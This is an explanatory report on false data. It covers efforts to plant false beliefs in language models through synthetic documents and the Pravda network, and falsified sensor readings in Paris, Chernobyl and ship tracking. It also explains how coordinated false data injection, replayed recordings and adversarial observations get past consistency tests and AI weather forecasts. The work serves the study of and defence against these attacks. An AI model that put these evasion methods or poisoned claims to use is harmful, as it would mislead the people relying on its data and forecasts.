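Slocum and colleagues found that labelling training documents as false mostly did not stop models from believing the claims in them. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in plausible ones. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, so they had not simply missed the notice.

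One possible explanation is that hundreds of words follow the notice, and the model can predict them better by absorbing the claim. It did work to train the model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model gave the true answer again. They suggest that the model had learned the claim as part of an act. The instruction gave less protection in ordinary documents than in conversations.

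Even if the "EXERCISE" banner on the earthquake drill page described earlier survived text extraction, a model might still learn from the page that the earthquake happened. One page would have far less effect than the experiment's 40,000 documents, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on the banner. The banner is more useful before training, when a developer's software can find it and remove the page or set it aside.

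### The Pravda network

Governments are also suspected of planting false reports. In February 2024, the French agency VIGINUM exposed a group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Counts of its sites range from about 150 to more than 190. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this "LLM grooming".

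In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false narratives from the network. The chatbots repeated the narratives in about a third of their answers.

The audit does not establish that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, although Alliance for Securing Democracy treats it as evidence that they had. Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests that they found the articles through live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data", although the headline says "training data". Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*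 argues that outsiders can detect grooming only from chatbots' answers, since companies disclose little about their training data. But the same false answer can come from training data or live search. Asking the questions again with web search switched off would help to show which was the source.

How a claim reaches a chatbot may also affect how firmly the chatbot holds to it. Slocum and colleagues found that a model given a false fact in its instructions would use it but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models trained to accept facts supplied this way gave in to repeated objections. A retrieved web page is also part of a model's input, so a model may give up a claim it found by search more easily than one it learned in training.

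Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts from locations in Manchester and Bern. According to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attribute such references to data voids, which are questions on which a search finds few reliable sources. A chatbot that relies on search results for these questions will sometimes use a Pravda page.

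Alyukov and colleagues used different prompts and fewer chatbots than NewsGuard, and the companies may have changed their systems between the two studies, so the 5% figure does not refute NewsGuard's figure of one third. Data voids do not rule out manipulation either, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes this happening when a story spreads across fringe outlets until search tools pick it up.

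Training remains a plausible way for Pravda articles to influence models' answers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, and language models commonly train on Wikipedia. The developers of one multilingual model removed the network's sites from their training data as a precaution (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026), which does not show what the model would have learned from them. Citations in some answers show that models retrieved Pravda articles live, but none of these studies showed that training on the articles caused any of the other answers.

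### An invented disease

Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, and that ChatGPT suggested it to users who described sore eyes and pink eyelids. Her fake papers thanked Starfleet Academy and stated that she had made the research up. As in the labelling experiment, this admission did not stop a model from repeating the false claims.

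The timing of the case suggests that chatbots first found the claim through search, although reports often blame training. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates an answer from Microsoft's Copilot to 13 April 2024 and says that chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. Companies usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it, whereas a search engine can find a new page within days. If the date is right, Copilot probably found the claim through search. Later answers from other chatbots could have come from search or training, and the published accounts do not establish which.

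*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India made the same mistake and cited the fake papers as genuine in the medical journal Cureus. Cureus later retracted their article, but a crawler that had already copied it would have stored it without the retraction notice.

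## What do documented cases of false sensor readings look like?

The best-known cases involve sudden jumps or impossible positions that other sensors did not confirm. In April 2026, the temperature reading from a thermometer at a Paris airport rose five degrees in 12 minutes while the day was cooling. In February 2022, dozens of radiation detectors near Chernobyl reported brief spikes as Russian troops arrived. Warships have appeared on public tracking maps in places where satellite images show open water. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible in any of these cases, and experts disagree about whether anyone falsified the Chernobyl readings.

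### Where someone can falsify a reading

Someone can interfere with a temperature reading at any stage from measurement to display. The surrounding air warms or cools the thermometer, which converts its response into a number. A cable or radio link carries the number to a computer, a database stores it, and a website or screen displays it.

| Stage | Example of interference | Case |
|---|---|---|
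| Surroundings of the sensor | Heating the air around a thermometer | Paris, 2026 (suspected) |
| Device | Blocking the intake of an air-pollution monitor | Xi'an, China, 2016 (proven in court) |
| Transmission | Sending an invented position, or disturbing a radio link | False ship positions, 2020–21; one explanation for Chernobyl, 2022 |
| Database | Inserting or changing stored values | Another explanation for Chernobyl, 2022 |
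| Published display | Showing data that no sensor sent | NORAD, 1979 (an accident) |

The Xi'an case is the clearest because a court established what happened. Local environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes of air-quality monitors. The gauze filtered out some of the pollution before the instruments could measure it. The court jailed the officials in 2017, and China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other judges.

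The evidence left by interference depends on the stage at which it happens. A heater used to raise a thermometer's reading also warms nearby instruments, so their readings may change too. Editing a database doesn't affect the instruments, but if a device keeps its own log, that log will no longer match the database.

### The Paris thermometer

Météo-France, the French weather service, has an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. In early April 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains that these bets depended on a single sensor, with no averaging across stations and no human check. Anyone able to warm that sensor for a few minutes could decide the result.

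On the evening of 6 April, the temperature reading rose by four degrees in 12 minutes and dropped again five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). A larger jump followed on 15 April, when the reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Each spike set the day's highest recorded temperature.

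Other reports give slightly different figures. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, relaying a New York Times article, describes a rise on 15 April from 16.1 °C at 9 p.m. to 22.2 °C at 9.30 p.m., and a return to 16.1 °C half an hour later. These temperatures correspond to whole degrees Fahrenheit (61 and 72 °F), so the discrepancy probably comes from unit conversion and the use of half-hourly readings.

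A natural cause is hard to reconcile with the readings from other stations. Zonebourse reports that the surrounding stations stayed at around 18 °C on 6 April, and Clubic says they recorded no comparable jump and no change in wind or humidity. A large mass of warm air would probably have reached more than one station.

The reported drop in humidity at the airport on 15 April fits a source of dry heat better than the boiling water that some bettors suggested. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cool air, so heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. Warming it from 16.9 to 21.9 °C lowers relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 70% to 51%. The drop also makes a later edit to the temperature record less likely, if the station measures humidity separately, because such an edit would have left the humidity reading unchanged.

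The most popular theory is that someone used a hairdryer on the sensor, but this is speculation from an online forum. The exact cause was still unconfirmed when CNN published *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in April. The sensor would have been easy to approach. Clubic describes a one-metre-high fence beside a public road, with no camera covering the area. Someone has since fitted a padlock to the door of the instrument shelter.

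### What the bets add to the evidence

Kennedy and colleagues report winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that the first payout went to an account only a few days old. It also reports that Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, found a trader who had bought shares shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake. A winning share on Polymarket pays $1, so this trader would have paid just over half a cent per share, implying a probability of about 0.6%.

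One trader won more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that 18 °C would not be the day's highest temperature, according to The Straits Times. Any other maximum would have paid out, so if the trader was involved in the tampering, they only needed to heat the sensor clearly past the afternoon's peak, not to an exact temperature.

The winnings alone prove little, because with so many people betting on the weather, a faulty thermometer could also have produced a lucky winner. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in total, each more than double the usual amount for April, but some of that money may have come from traders who reacted to the jump. The purchase just before the second spike is harder to explain as a reaction. A fault could also have produced a profitable evening peak twice in nine days, but that would be quite a coincidence.

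Météo-France may have stronger evidence. It told DL News that its complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data, but its spokesman declined to give The Straits Times any details.

### Who noticed, and what investigators have established

Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes, and some Polymarket traders questioned the results. Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist, was among those who reported the anomaly to Météo-France. According to Antena 3, he had set his phone to alert him to extreme temperature changes. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out when a measurement reaches an agreed level, so he had a commercial reason to watch the airport's station.

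The first warning did not prevent the second payout, because Polymarket was still using the same sensor nine days later. It switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. According to Ta Nea, Polymarket made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. Aakash Gupta, a prediction-market analyst quoted by Clubic, objected that Polymarket had replaced one exposed sensor with another.

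Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The offence carries up to seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to Ta Nea. On 4 May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened an investigation and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026).

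ANJ, the French gambling regulator, mentioned the investigation on 17 July when it announced that it was blocking Polymarket's website, saying only that the weather sensors "may have been hacked". An AFP report on the announcement, The Straits Times' *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket*, states as fact that someone hacked a probe to fix bets. ANJ blocked the site on the legal ground that it advertises illegal gambling. Polymarket is contesting the ban, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026), but that dispute may end without establishing what happened to the thermometer. By early October 2026, no news report had identified a suspect or described an arrest, and investigators had not publicly explained the spikes.

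### The Chernobyl radiation spikes

Russian troops entered the exclusion zone around the former Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 24 February 2022. Automatic detectors there soon reported 63 spikes in gamma radiation from 42 stations at 13 timestamps. The BBC reported that the reading at one station near the destroyed reactor rose from about 3 to 65 microsieverts per hour. Ukraine's nuclear regulator initially passed on the explanation that heavy military vehicles had stirred up soil still contaminated from the 1986 accident.

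Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) rejected the soil explanation in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. The main problem is that a twentyfold increase would require an enormous amount of contaminated dust to collect around the detector. A detector in the zone already registers gamma rays from the contaminated ground around it, and vehicles can move that soil and throw some of it into the air, but they do not add radioactivity to it. The paper also considers a leak from the plant implausible.

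Ruben Santamarta, a Spanish security researcher, argued in 2023 that the spikes showed possible evidence of fabrication, partly because of their timing. The 63 spikes occurred at only 13 timestamps, so on average almost five stations spiked at once, although the stations are spread over a large area. The readings also returned quickly to their usual level, whereas dust takes time to settle and leaves some contamination where it lands. Santamarta also compared pairs of stations, because real contamination drifting through the air should reach neighbouring detectors at times and strengths that fit the wind and the distance between them.

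These patterns are evidence against dust as the cause, but they do not show that anyone fabricated the readings. Wood and colleagues suggested that interference with the network's wireless signals might be responsible. Military radio equipment could disturb several stations at once, and their readings would recover as soon as it was switched off or moved away.

Interference does not easily explain the readings either, because noise on a digital link usually makes a message unreadable and would seldom turn one valid dose rate into another. Noise inside a detector is a more plausible cause, because many detectors count electrical pulses and can mistake a disturbance for radiation. If the detectors kept their own logs, comparing these with the central database might help settle the question, because interference at the detector would appear in both records, while a later edit to the database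 would leave the logs unchanged.

The spikes are fabricated sensor data if someone deliberately inserted them into the database, but they are closer to an instrument fault if they were a side effect of ordinary military radio traffic. Nobody has proved either explanation or shown that a particular person or government was responsible.

### Warships on an empty sea

Large ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed so that other vessels can avoid them. Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the messages, and public websites plot them on maps. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, but anyone with suitable software can write a message with a real ship's identity and an invented position.

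In *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, reported false AIS tracks for nearly 100 warships, beginning in August 2020. On 17 September 2020, for example, AIS data showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships heading towards the Irish Sea, but a satellite image of the area showed no ships at those positions.

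This comparison works well for a large ship. The European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free to use, can distinguish features about 10 metres across, so a carrier 280 metres long would span about 28 pixels. The images also don't depend on anything the ship transmits. However, the comparison requires clear skies and a satellite overhead at the right time, so it can check a ship's position only occasionally.

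The false tracks appeared in data from shore-based receivers but not in satellite data. Someone may therefore have fed invented messages directly into the networks that share AIS data online, without transmitting anything at sea. In that case, the false ships would have appeared on public maps but not on the equipment of other ships.

In June 2021, AIS data showed HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea. USNI News reported that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. Nobody has publicly established who created these or the other false tracks.

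### Smaller changes and training data

These cases probably give a misleading picture of falsified readings in general, because they are the ones people noticed. Hallali's alert responded to an extreme change, and the warships were large enough to look for in a satellite image. Someone who warmed the Paris sensor by one degree on a hot afternoon might also have won a bet, but the reading would have looked like ordinary weather. Formal comparisons with neighbouring stations can detect some changes that a person would miss, as the next section explains.

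According to Zonebourse, the airport station's measurements go into public databases, so the Paris readings could have reached developers of forecasting models. But none of the reports on the Paris case shows that the two spikes entered a model's training set.

The effect on a model would depend on how its developers used the data. A year of half-hourly readings contains 17,520 values, so a few false ones would hardly change a model that learned from all of them equally. They would distort a record of daily maximums more. The second spike raised that day's maximum by 3.1 °C, and the first probably raised the maximum on its day by 3 or 4 °C. If both stayed in the archive, the station's average daily maximum for April 2026 would be about 0.2 °C too high. The false readings could affect a model trained to predict sudden evening warming much more, because genuine examples are rare and the two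 false ones might be a large share of its training examples.

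## How do consistency tests catch false readings, and when do they fail?

A consistency test compares a reading with something it should agree with, such as the previous reading, a nearby instrument or a physical limit. It is good at catching a large change to one sensor among many. It fails if the false readings agree with one another or repeat genuine ones, and it often misses changes smaller than the sensors' ordinary errors. Weather services have used such tests for decades, mainly to find faulty instruments.

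### Four checks on a weather reading

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects observations from many organisations in a system called MADIS and checks them automatically. NOAA ranks the checks in three levels, with level 3 the most sophisticated. The table shows the checks applied to a thermometer that someone warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C, as may have happened at the Paris airport.

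| Check | Level | What it compares | Would the warmed thermometer pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible range | 1 | The reading with fixed limits | Yes |
| Rate of change | 2 | The reading with earlier ones from the same station | Depends on the limit |
| Agreement between variables | 2 | Temperature with humidity, for example | Yes |
| Agreement with neighbours | 2 and 3 | The station with others nearby | Probably not |

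The limits for possible values are wide. NOAA's *MADIS RSAS Quality Control* gives −60 and 130 °F (−51 and 54 °C) for air temperature. These limits catch a broken sensor or a reading in the wrong unit, but anyone who invents a temperature will probably choose one between them.

NOAA's *MADIS Meteorological Surface Quality Control* describes the rate-of-change check, which limits how fast each value may rise or fall. Warming by 5 °C in 12 minutes is a rate of 25 °C an hour, which is unusually fast. But a service that compares only hourly readings would find a rise of at most 5 °C in an hour, which can happen on a sunny morning, and would miss a spike that began and ended between two readings. Someone could also stay below the limit by warming the sensor slowly.

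Physical laws link some variables. For example, the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense, cannot be higher than the air temperature. Heating air lowers its relative humidity but doesn't change its dew point, so the temperature and humidity readings remain consistent. If someone instead changed only the temperature in a database, from 16.9 to 21.9 °C, and left the humidity at 70%, the implied dew point would jump from about 11.4 to 16.2 °C. That is still below the air temperature, but the jump might fail a rate-of-change check.

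Comparing a station with its neighbours offers the best chance of catching the warmed thermometer. A service can use the surrounding stations to estimate what a station should report, and question the reading if the difference is too large. The permitted difference has to allow for hills, coasts and local showers, so a false rise of one degree would often pass. The check also weakens when many stations change together, as the radiation detectors near Chernobyl did. met.no's *NORDKLIM*, which describes practice in the Nordic weather services, separates these comparisons from single-station checks, which suit real-time use because they need no data from other stations.

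*Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization, recommends checking the raw signal at the station and then checking the processed data. The first check can find a failing sensor, but it cannot find an edit that someone makes after the reading has left the station.

A failed check does not always remove the reading. NOAA's *MADIS QC Information* describes the one-letter code that NOAA attaches to each observation. A reading that fails at level 1 counts as rejected, but one that passes level 1 and fails a later check is only "questioned". A data pipeline that copies the temperature but drops the code would treat a questioned reading like any other.

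Services have good reason to be cautious about deleting readings, because genuine extremes also look odd. Durre and Menne (2010) describe a system of 19 tests for daily weather records. Its developers reviewed random samples of the values each test flagged and set the threshold so that few flagged values were genuine. They ran comparisons between stations after earlier tests had removed the obvious errors, because the comparisons work better that way. The system flagged 3.6 million of more than 1.5 billion values, or 0.24%. Thresholds chosen this way will let through many small errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

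### The residual test

Engineers can combine many comparisons in one calculation. Suppose *z* is a list of readings and *x* a list of the unknown conditions that the sensors are measuring. If the readings depend on the conditions in a simple proportional way, then

z = Hx + e,

where *H* is a matrix of fixed numbers that gives the reading each sensor should show under any given conditions, and *e* is random error. The software finds the estimate of *x* that fits the readings best, written x̂. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that this estimate leaves unexplained. The test squares each sensor's residual, divides it by the variance of that sensor's noise, and adds up the results:

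J = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + …

If *J* exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) explains that power companies use this test to find bad meter readings. When the errors follow a bell curve, *J* follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. An engineer can therefore choose a threshold that gives any desired rate of false alarms.

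For example, three thermometers in one place might read 17.0, 16.9 and 21.9 °C, each with noise of 0.5 °C. The temperature is the only unknown, and *H* is a column of three ones. The best estimate is the average, 18.6 °C, and the residuals are −1.6, −1.7 and 3.3. Their squares add up to 16.34, and dividing by the noise variance of 0.25 gives a *J* of about 65. With genuine readings, *J* would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time, so the alarm is almost certainly right.

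The third thermometer has the largest residual, so it is the suspect. A common procedure is to remove the suspect and repeat the test. Without it, the estimate is 16.95 °C and *J* is only 0.02.

Smaller changes are much harder to catch. The next table gives the chance of an alarm when one of the three thermometers reads too high, assuming the test runs every half hour.

| | Threshold of 9.2 | Threshold of 13.8 |
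|---|---|---|
| False alarms in a year | about 175 | about 18 |
| One thermometer 1 °C too high | 12% | 3% |
| 2 °C too high | 65% | 38% |
| 3 °C too high | 98% | 90% |

*Chance of an alarm from a single test, except in the first row.*

The test might miss a brief change, but it has many more chances to detect one that lasts for days. Averaging the residuals over time would make a constant error of 1 °C easy to find.

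The test also needs more readings than unknowns. With a single thermometer, the best estimate of the temperature is whatever the thermometer reads, so the residual is always zero. When a bet depends on one sensor, as those in Paris did, the test can't catch a false reading unless somebody adds data from other stations.

### False readings that agree

Suppose someone warms two of the three thermometers, so that they read 17.0, 21.9 and 21.9 °C. *J* is about 64, which still triggers the alarm. But the average is now 20.3 °C, and the thermometer that nobody touched has the largest residual. Removing it leaves two readings that agree exactly but are both wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe this problem as well known in power grids, where engineers had developed more complex methods for finding several related errors at once.

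The three researchers proved that a suitably coordinated change defeats those methods too. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimated conditions by some amount *c*. The attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the conditions really had shifted by *c*. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

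This is the old residual. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

For the thermometers, this means raising all three readings by the same amount. Genuine readings of 17.0, 16.9 and 16.9 °C give a *J* of 0.03. Raising each by 5 °C gives 22.0, 21.9 and 21.9 °C, and *J* is still 0.03. Changing the threshold would not help, because working thermometers would give these same three readings on a warmer day.

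In a power grid, the attacker has to change different meters by different amounts, but does not have to change them all. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that an attacker usually had to control only ten of them to shift one estimated quantity by a chosen amount.

Such an attack is harder in a real grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of the paper, note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and must alter meters that are mostly in guarded places. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong. The proof applies to a simplified, linear model of a grid, which is less accurate for large grids. However, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the test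 can also miss physically consistent false readings in the more realistic, nonlinear model.

The proof shows that an attacker has to alter every reading that *Hc* affects to avoid detection, so a sensor out of the attacker's reach can expose the change. If a fourth thermometer still reads 17.1 °C while the others read about 22, *J* rises to 70, well above the 99% threshold of 11.3 for four readings. The test alone would flag the fourth thermometer as faulty, so the operator also has to know that this thermometer is trustworthy. In general, an attacker cannot make an undetectable change of this kind if the protected sensors alone are enough to determine all the unknown conditions. Officers in 1979 had a similar safeguard in the satellites and radars, which the test scenario never reached.

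### Replayed recordings

An attacker who knows nothing about *H* can still produce consistent readings by recording genuine ones and playing them back. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this to intruders who replay an old security video while they work undisturbed. In a factory, an attacker might record a few hours of normal temperatures from a tank, then send them to the control room the next day while overheating the tank.

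Control rooms usually test readings over time as well as against each other. The software predicts each reading from earlier ones and from the commands it has sent to the equipment. The test then adds up the squares of the residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, over a recent period. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* why this test often misses replayed recordings of earlier readings. The replayed readings have the same statistical properties as live ones, and in many systems the predictions soon adjust to them. After that, the test raises alarms no more often than it raises false alarms in normal operation. In other systems, the gap between predictions and replayed readings keeps growing, and the test catches the replay.

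A simple test is to search for repeated readings. If two thermometers with independent noise of 0.5 °C measure the same temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree, they agree exactly only about 6% of the time, so 20 matches in a row would almost never happen by chance. This test can expose a copied log, but an attacker can evade it by adding a little random noise to the copy.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a more robust method in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Engineers call this physical watermarking. It can help expose a replayed recording, which may contain the response to an old signal but not to the current one.

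In the tank, the controller might vary the heater at random so that the temperature typically moves by 0.3 °C up or down. Suppose for simplicity that each variation affects only one reading. Because the variations are known, the controller can subtract the expected movement from each reading. In normal operation, this leaves only the thermometer's noise, with a variance of 0.5², or 0.25. A replayed reading contains the movement from an earlier variation and lacks the movement from the current one. Each of these differences adds 0.3², or 0.09, so the variance rises to 0.43. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a test on ten readings would catch the replay about 20% of the time, and a test on 100 readings about 94% of the time.

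The secret signal makes control worse, because a heater that varies at random controls the temperature less well. Liu, Mo and Johansson show that this loss of performance grows in proportion to the variance of the signal, as does the average increase in the test result under a replay. Operators can therefore accept worse control to get a faster alarm, or a slower alarm to get better control. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) proposes analysing the frequencies in the signals instead, to avoid the loss of performance, and illustrates the method with a numerical example.

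Watermarking also fails to detect attackers who learn how the system behaves, according to Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*. An attacker who can see the controller's commands and knows how the tank responds could add the expected movement to the false readings.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call such methods active detection, because the defender alters the system to reveal an attack. This requires something the defender can alter. An engineer can vary a heater, and a guard can flicker the lights in a room and look for the flicker in the video. A weather service cannot warm the air over Paris at random moments to test its thermometers. It could put a tiny heater beside each one, and a response would indicate that the readings were live, but someone else may still have heated the air being measured.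 These methods cannot test a recording that a crawler collects years after the event, because it is too late to send a signal.

### Altered observations in AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasters test observations for consistency on a global scale. Observations rarely fall exactly on a forecasting model's grid points, so forecasters combine them with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere at each point, a process called data assimilation. Quality control compares incoming observations with each other and with the expected values. Small disagreements are normal because neither the instruments nor the short-range forecast is exact, so small deliberate changes could go undetected.

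Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested how far such changes could mislead GenCast, Google's AI forecasting model. GenCast was trained on past weather and predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the two most recent ones. The researchers picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the model's input from two days before that time to make it forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there.

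They measured the size of a change against the background error, which is the usual difference between the short-range forecast and the final estimate.

| False forecast | Added noise needed to reach the extreme threshold | Effect of the largest change tested (0.25%) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s stronger | 3.07% |
| Heat | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C warmer | 2.96% |
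| Rain | under 0.05% | 221 mm more in 12 hours | 0.20% |

*Added noise as a share of the background error's standard deviation. The chance of detection is for changes just large enough to reach the threshold.*

The paper's abstract describes this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is easy to misread as the share of readings altered. The percentages in the experiments describe how much noise the changes add, and the changes can spread over the whole globe. An attacker who could alter only one reading in a thousand would face a different problem. The researchers justify their limit by arguing that a single satellite has more influence than the limit allows, since about 100 weather satellites contribute data and a polar-orbiting one passes over every grid point about twice a day.

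The false readings in a power grid could be far from the truth as long as they agreed with each other. In the forecasting case, each change is tiny, and the damage comes from how the model responds to all of them together.

To estimate the chance of detection, Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal error was constant and that the defender knew its variance perfectly. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the grid contained more noise than it should. The test caught two earlier attacks more than 95% of the time in five of six cases, but it caught the new one at most 3.07% of the time. Because the test measures the total amount of noise and ignores how the noise is arranged, a detector that looks for suspicious patterns might still catch the new attack.

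The researchers also hid real disasters from the forecasts. With changes made two and a half days before each event's peak, GenCast no longer forecast heavy rain in the target region from Cyclone Amphan (2020), and it placed Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans. When they hid the 2006 European heat wave, the altered forecast showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A human forecaster would probably have questioned that, though the researchers say an attacker could aim for a more believable temperature.

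The experiments assume a very capable attacker who has a full copy of the model, which is realistic for the many weather models whose developers publish them. Without a copy, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error, and 1,000 trials on a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days. The researchers also changed the finished grid directly. A real attacker could change only the observations that go into it, and data assimilation would mix those with data from many other sources. Forecasters also update their predictions continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their limits on the changes compensate for changing the grid directly. This is plausible, but they did not pass altered satellite readings through a forecasting centre's assimilation system.

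One possible defence is to run a traditional, physics-based forecast whenever the AI model predicts an extreme event. Imgrund and colleagues object that this check would never run if an attacker had hidden the event, because the AI model would not predict it. A disagreement between the two forecasts would not prove tampering, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier. They recommend delaying large-scale use of AI forecasting until its data sources are fully trustworthy. They also reported the weakness to the GenCast developers, hoping to work with them on countermeasures.

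*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar weakness in another AI model, FourCastNet, again with an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could change its input directly. Changing only the temperature, or only the values over South America, altered the forecast substantially. In earlier tests, small random errors in the input had hardly affected FourCastNet's average forecast, so good performance on ordinary noise does not guarantee resistance to deliberate changes. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a meteorologist could easily notice the changes if the attacker made no effort to keep them small, smooth and physically realistic.

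## Can a classifier tell generated sensor data from recorded data?

A classifier can tell generated sensor data from recorded data almost perfectly if it was trained on output from the same generator and on genuine recordings of the same kind. It does much worse on output from a generator it wasn't trained on. *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift* (Soi, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary classifier set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine recordings. The classifier caught 57% of the series from three unfamiliar generators, but only 15% of those from the most realistic one.

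A developer would want such a classifier when the consistency tests in the previous section can't be used. For example, a file in a public repository may hold the readings of a single sensor, with no neighbouring station to compare them with and no live equipment to send a test signal to. The developer then has only the time series, a list of values measured at regular intervals.

### What generators can produce

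*Signal or Noise?* (Shuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six generative models on 12 types of signal from body sensors and medical equipment, including the electrical activity of the heart (ECG) and brain (EEG), wrist movement and blood sugar. The most reliable model overall used flow matching, which learns a gradual transformation from random noise to realistic data.

The researchers used two scores for signals made from a description alone. Precision measures realism as the share of generated signals that resemble real ones, and recall measures variety as the share of real signals that resemble a generated one.

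| Signal | What the model started from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | A written medical report | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Wrist movement | The name of an activity | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| EEG | The name of an emotion | 0.86 | 0.23 |

*Results for the flow-matching model.*

Almost every generated ECG looked plausible, but together they covered only a third of the variety in real ones. Someone checking a thousand ECGs from one generator might therefore notice that they vary too little, which can't be seen from a single ECG.

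When the models generated movement signals from only an activity label, quality fell as the length rose from 900 to 9,000 values. It fell much less when they filled a gap in a long recording, because they could use the genuine data on either side. The researchers rescaled every signal to run from −1 to 1, so their scores don't show whether a model reproduces absolute levels correctly.

In *Challenges and Limitations in the Synthetic Generation of mHealth Sensor Data*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2025) used generators to produce ten seconds of ECG together with ten seconds of skin conductance, which changes with sweating. They then trained six classifiers to tell the results from real recordings. On ECGs from the best generator, BioDiffusion, the classifiers' average accuracy was 73% to 89%, depending on the dataset. On its skin conductance signals, it was only 53% to 67%, where guessing would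 give 50%. Skin conductance changes slowly and has a simpler shape than an ECG, so a generator has less to get wrong.

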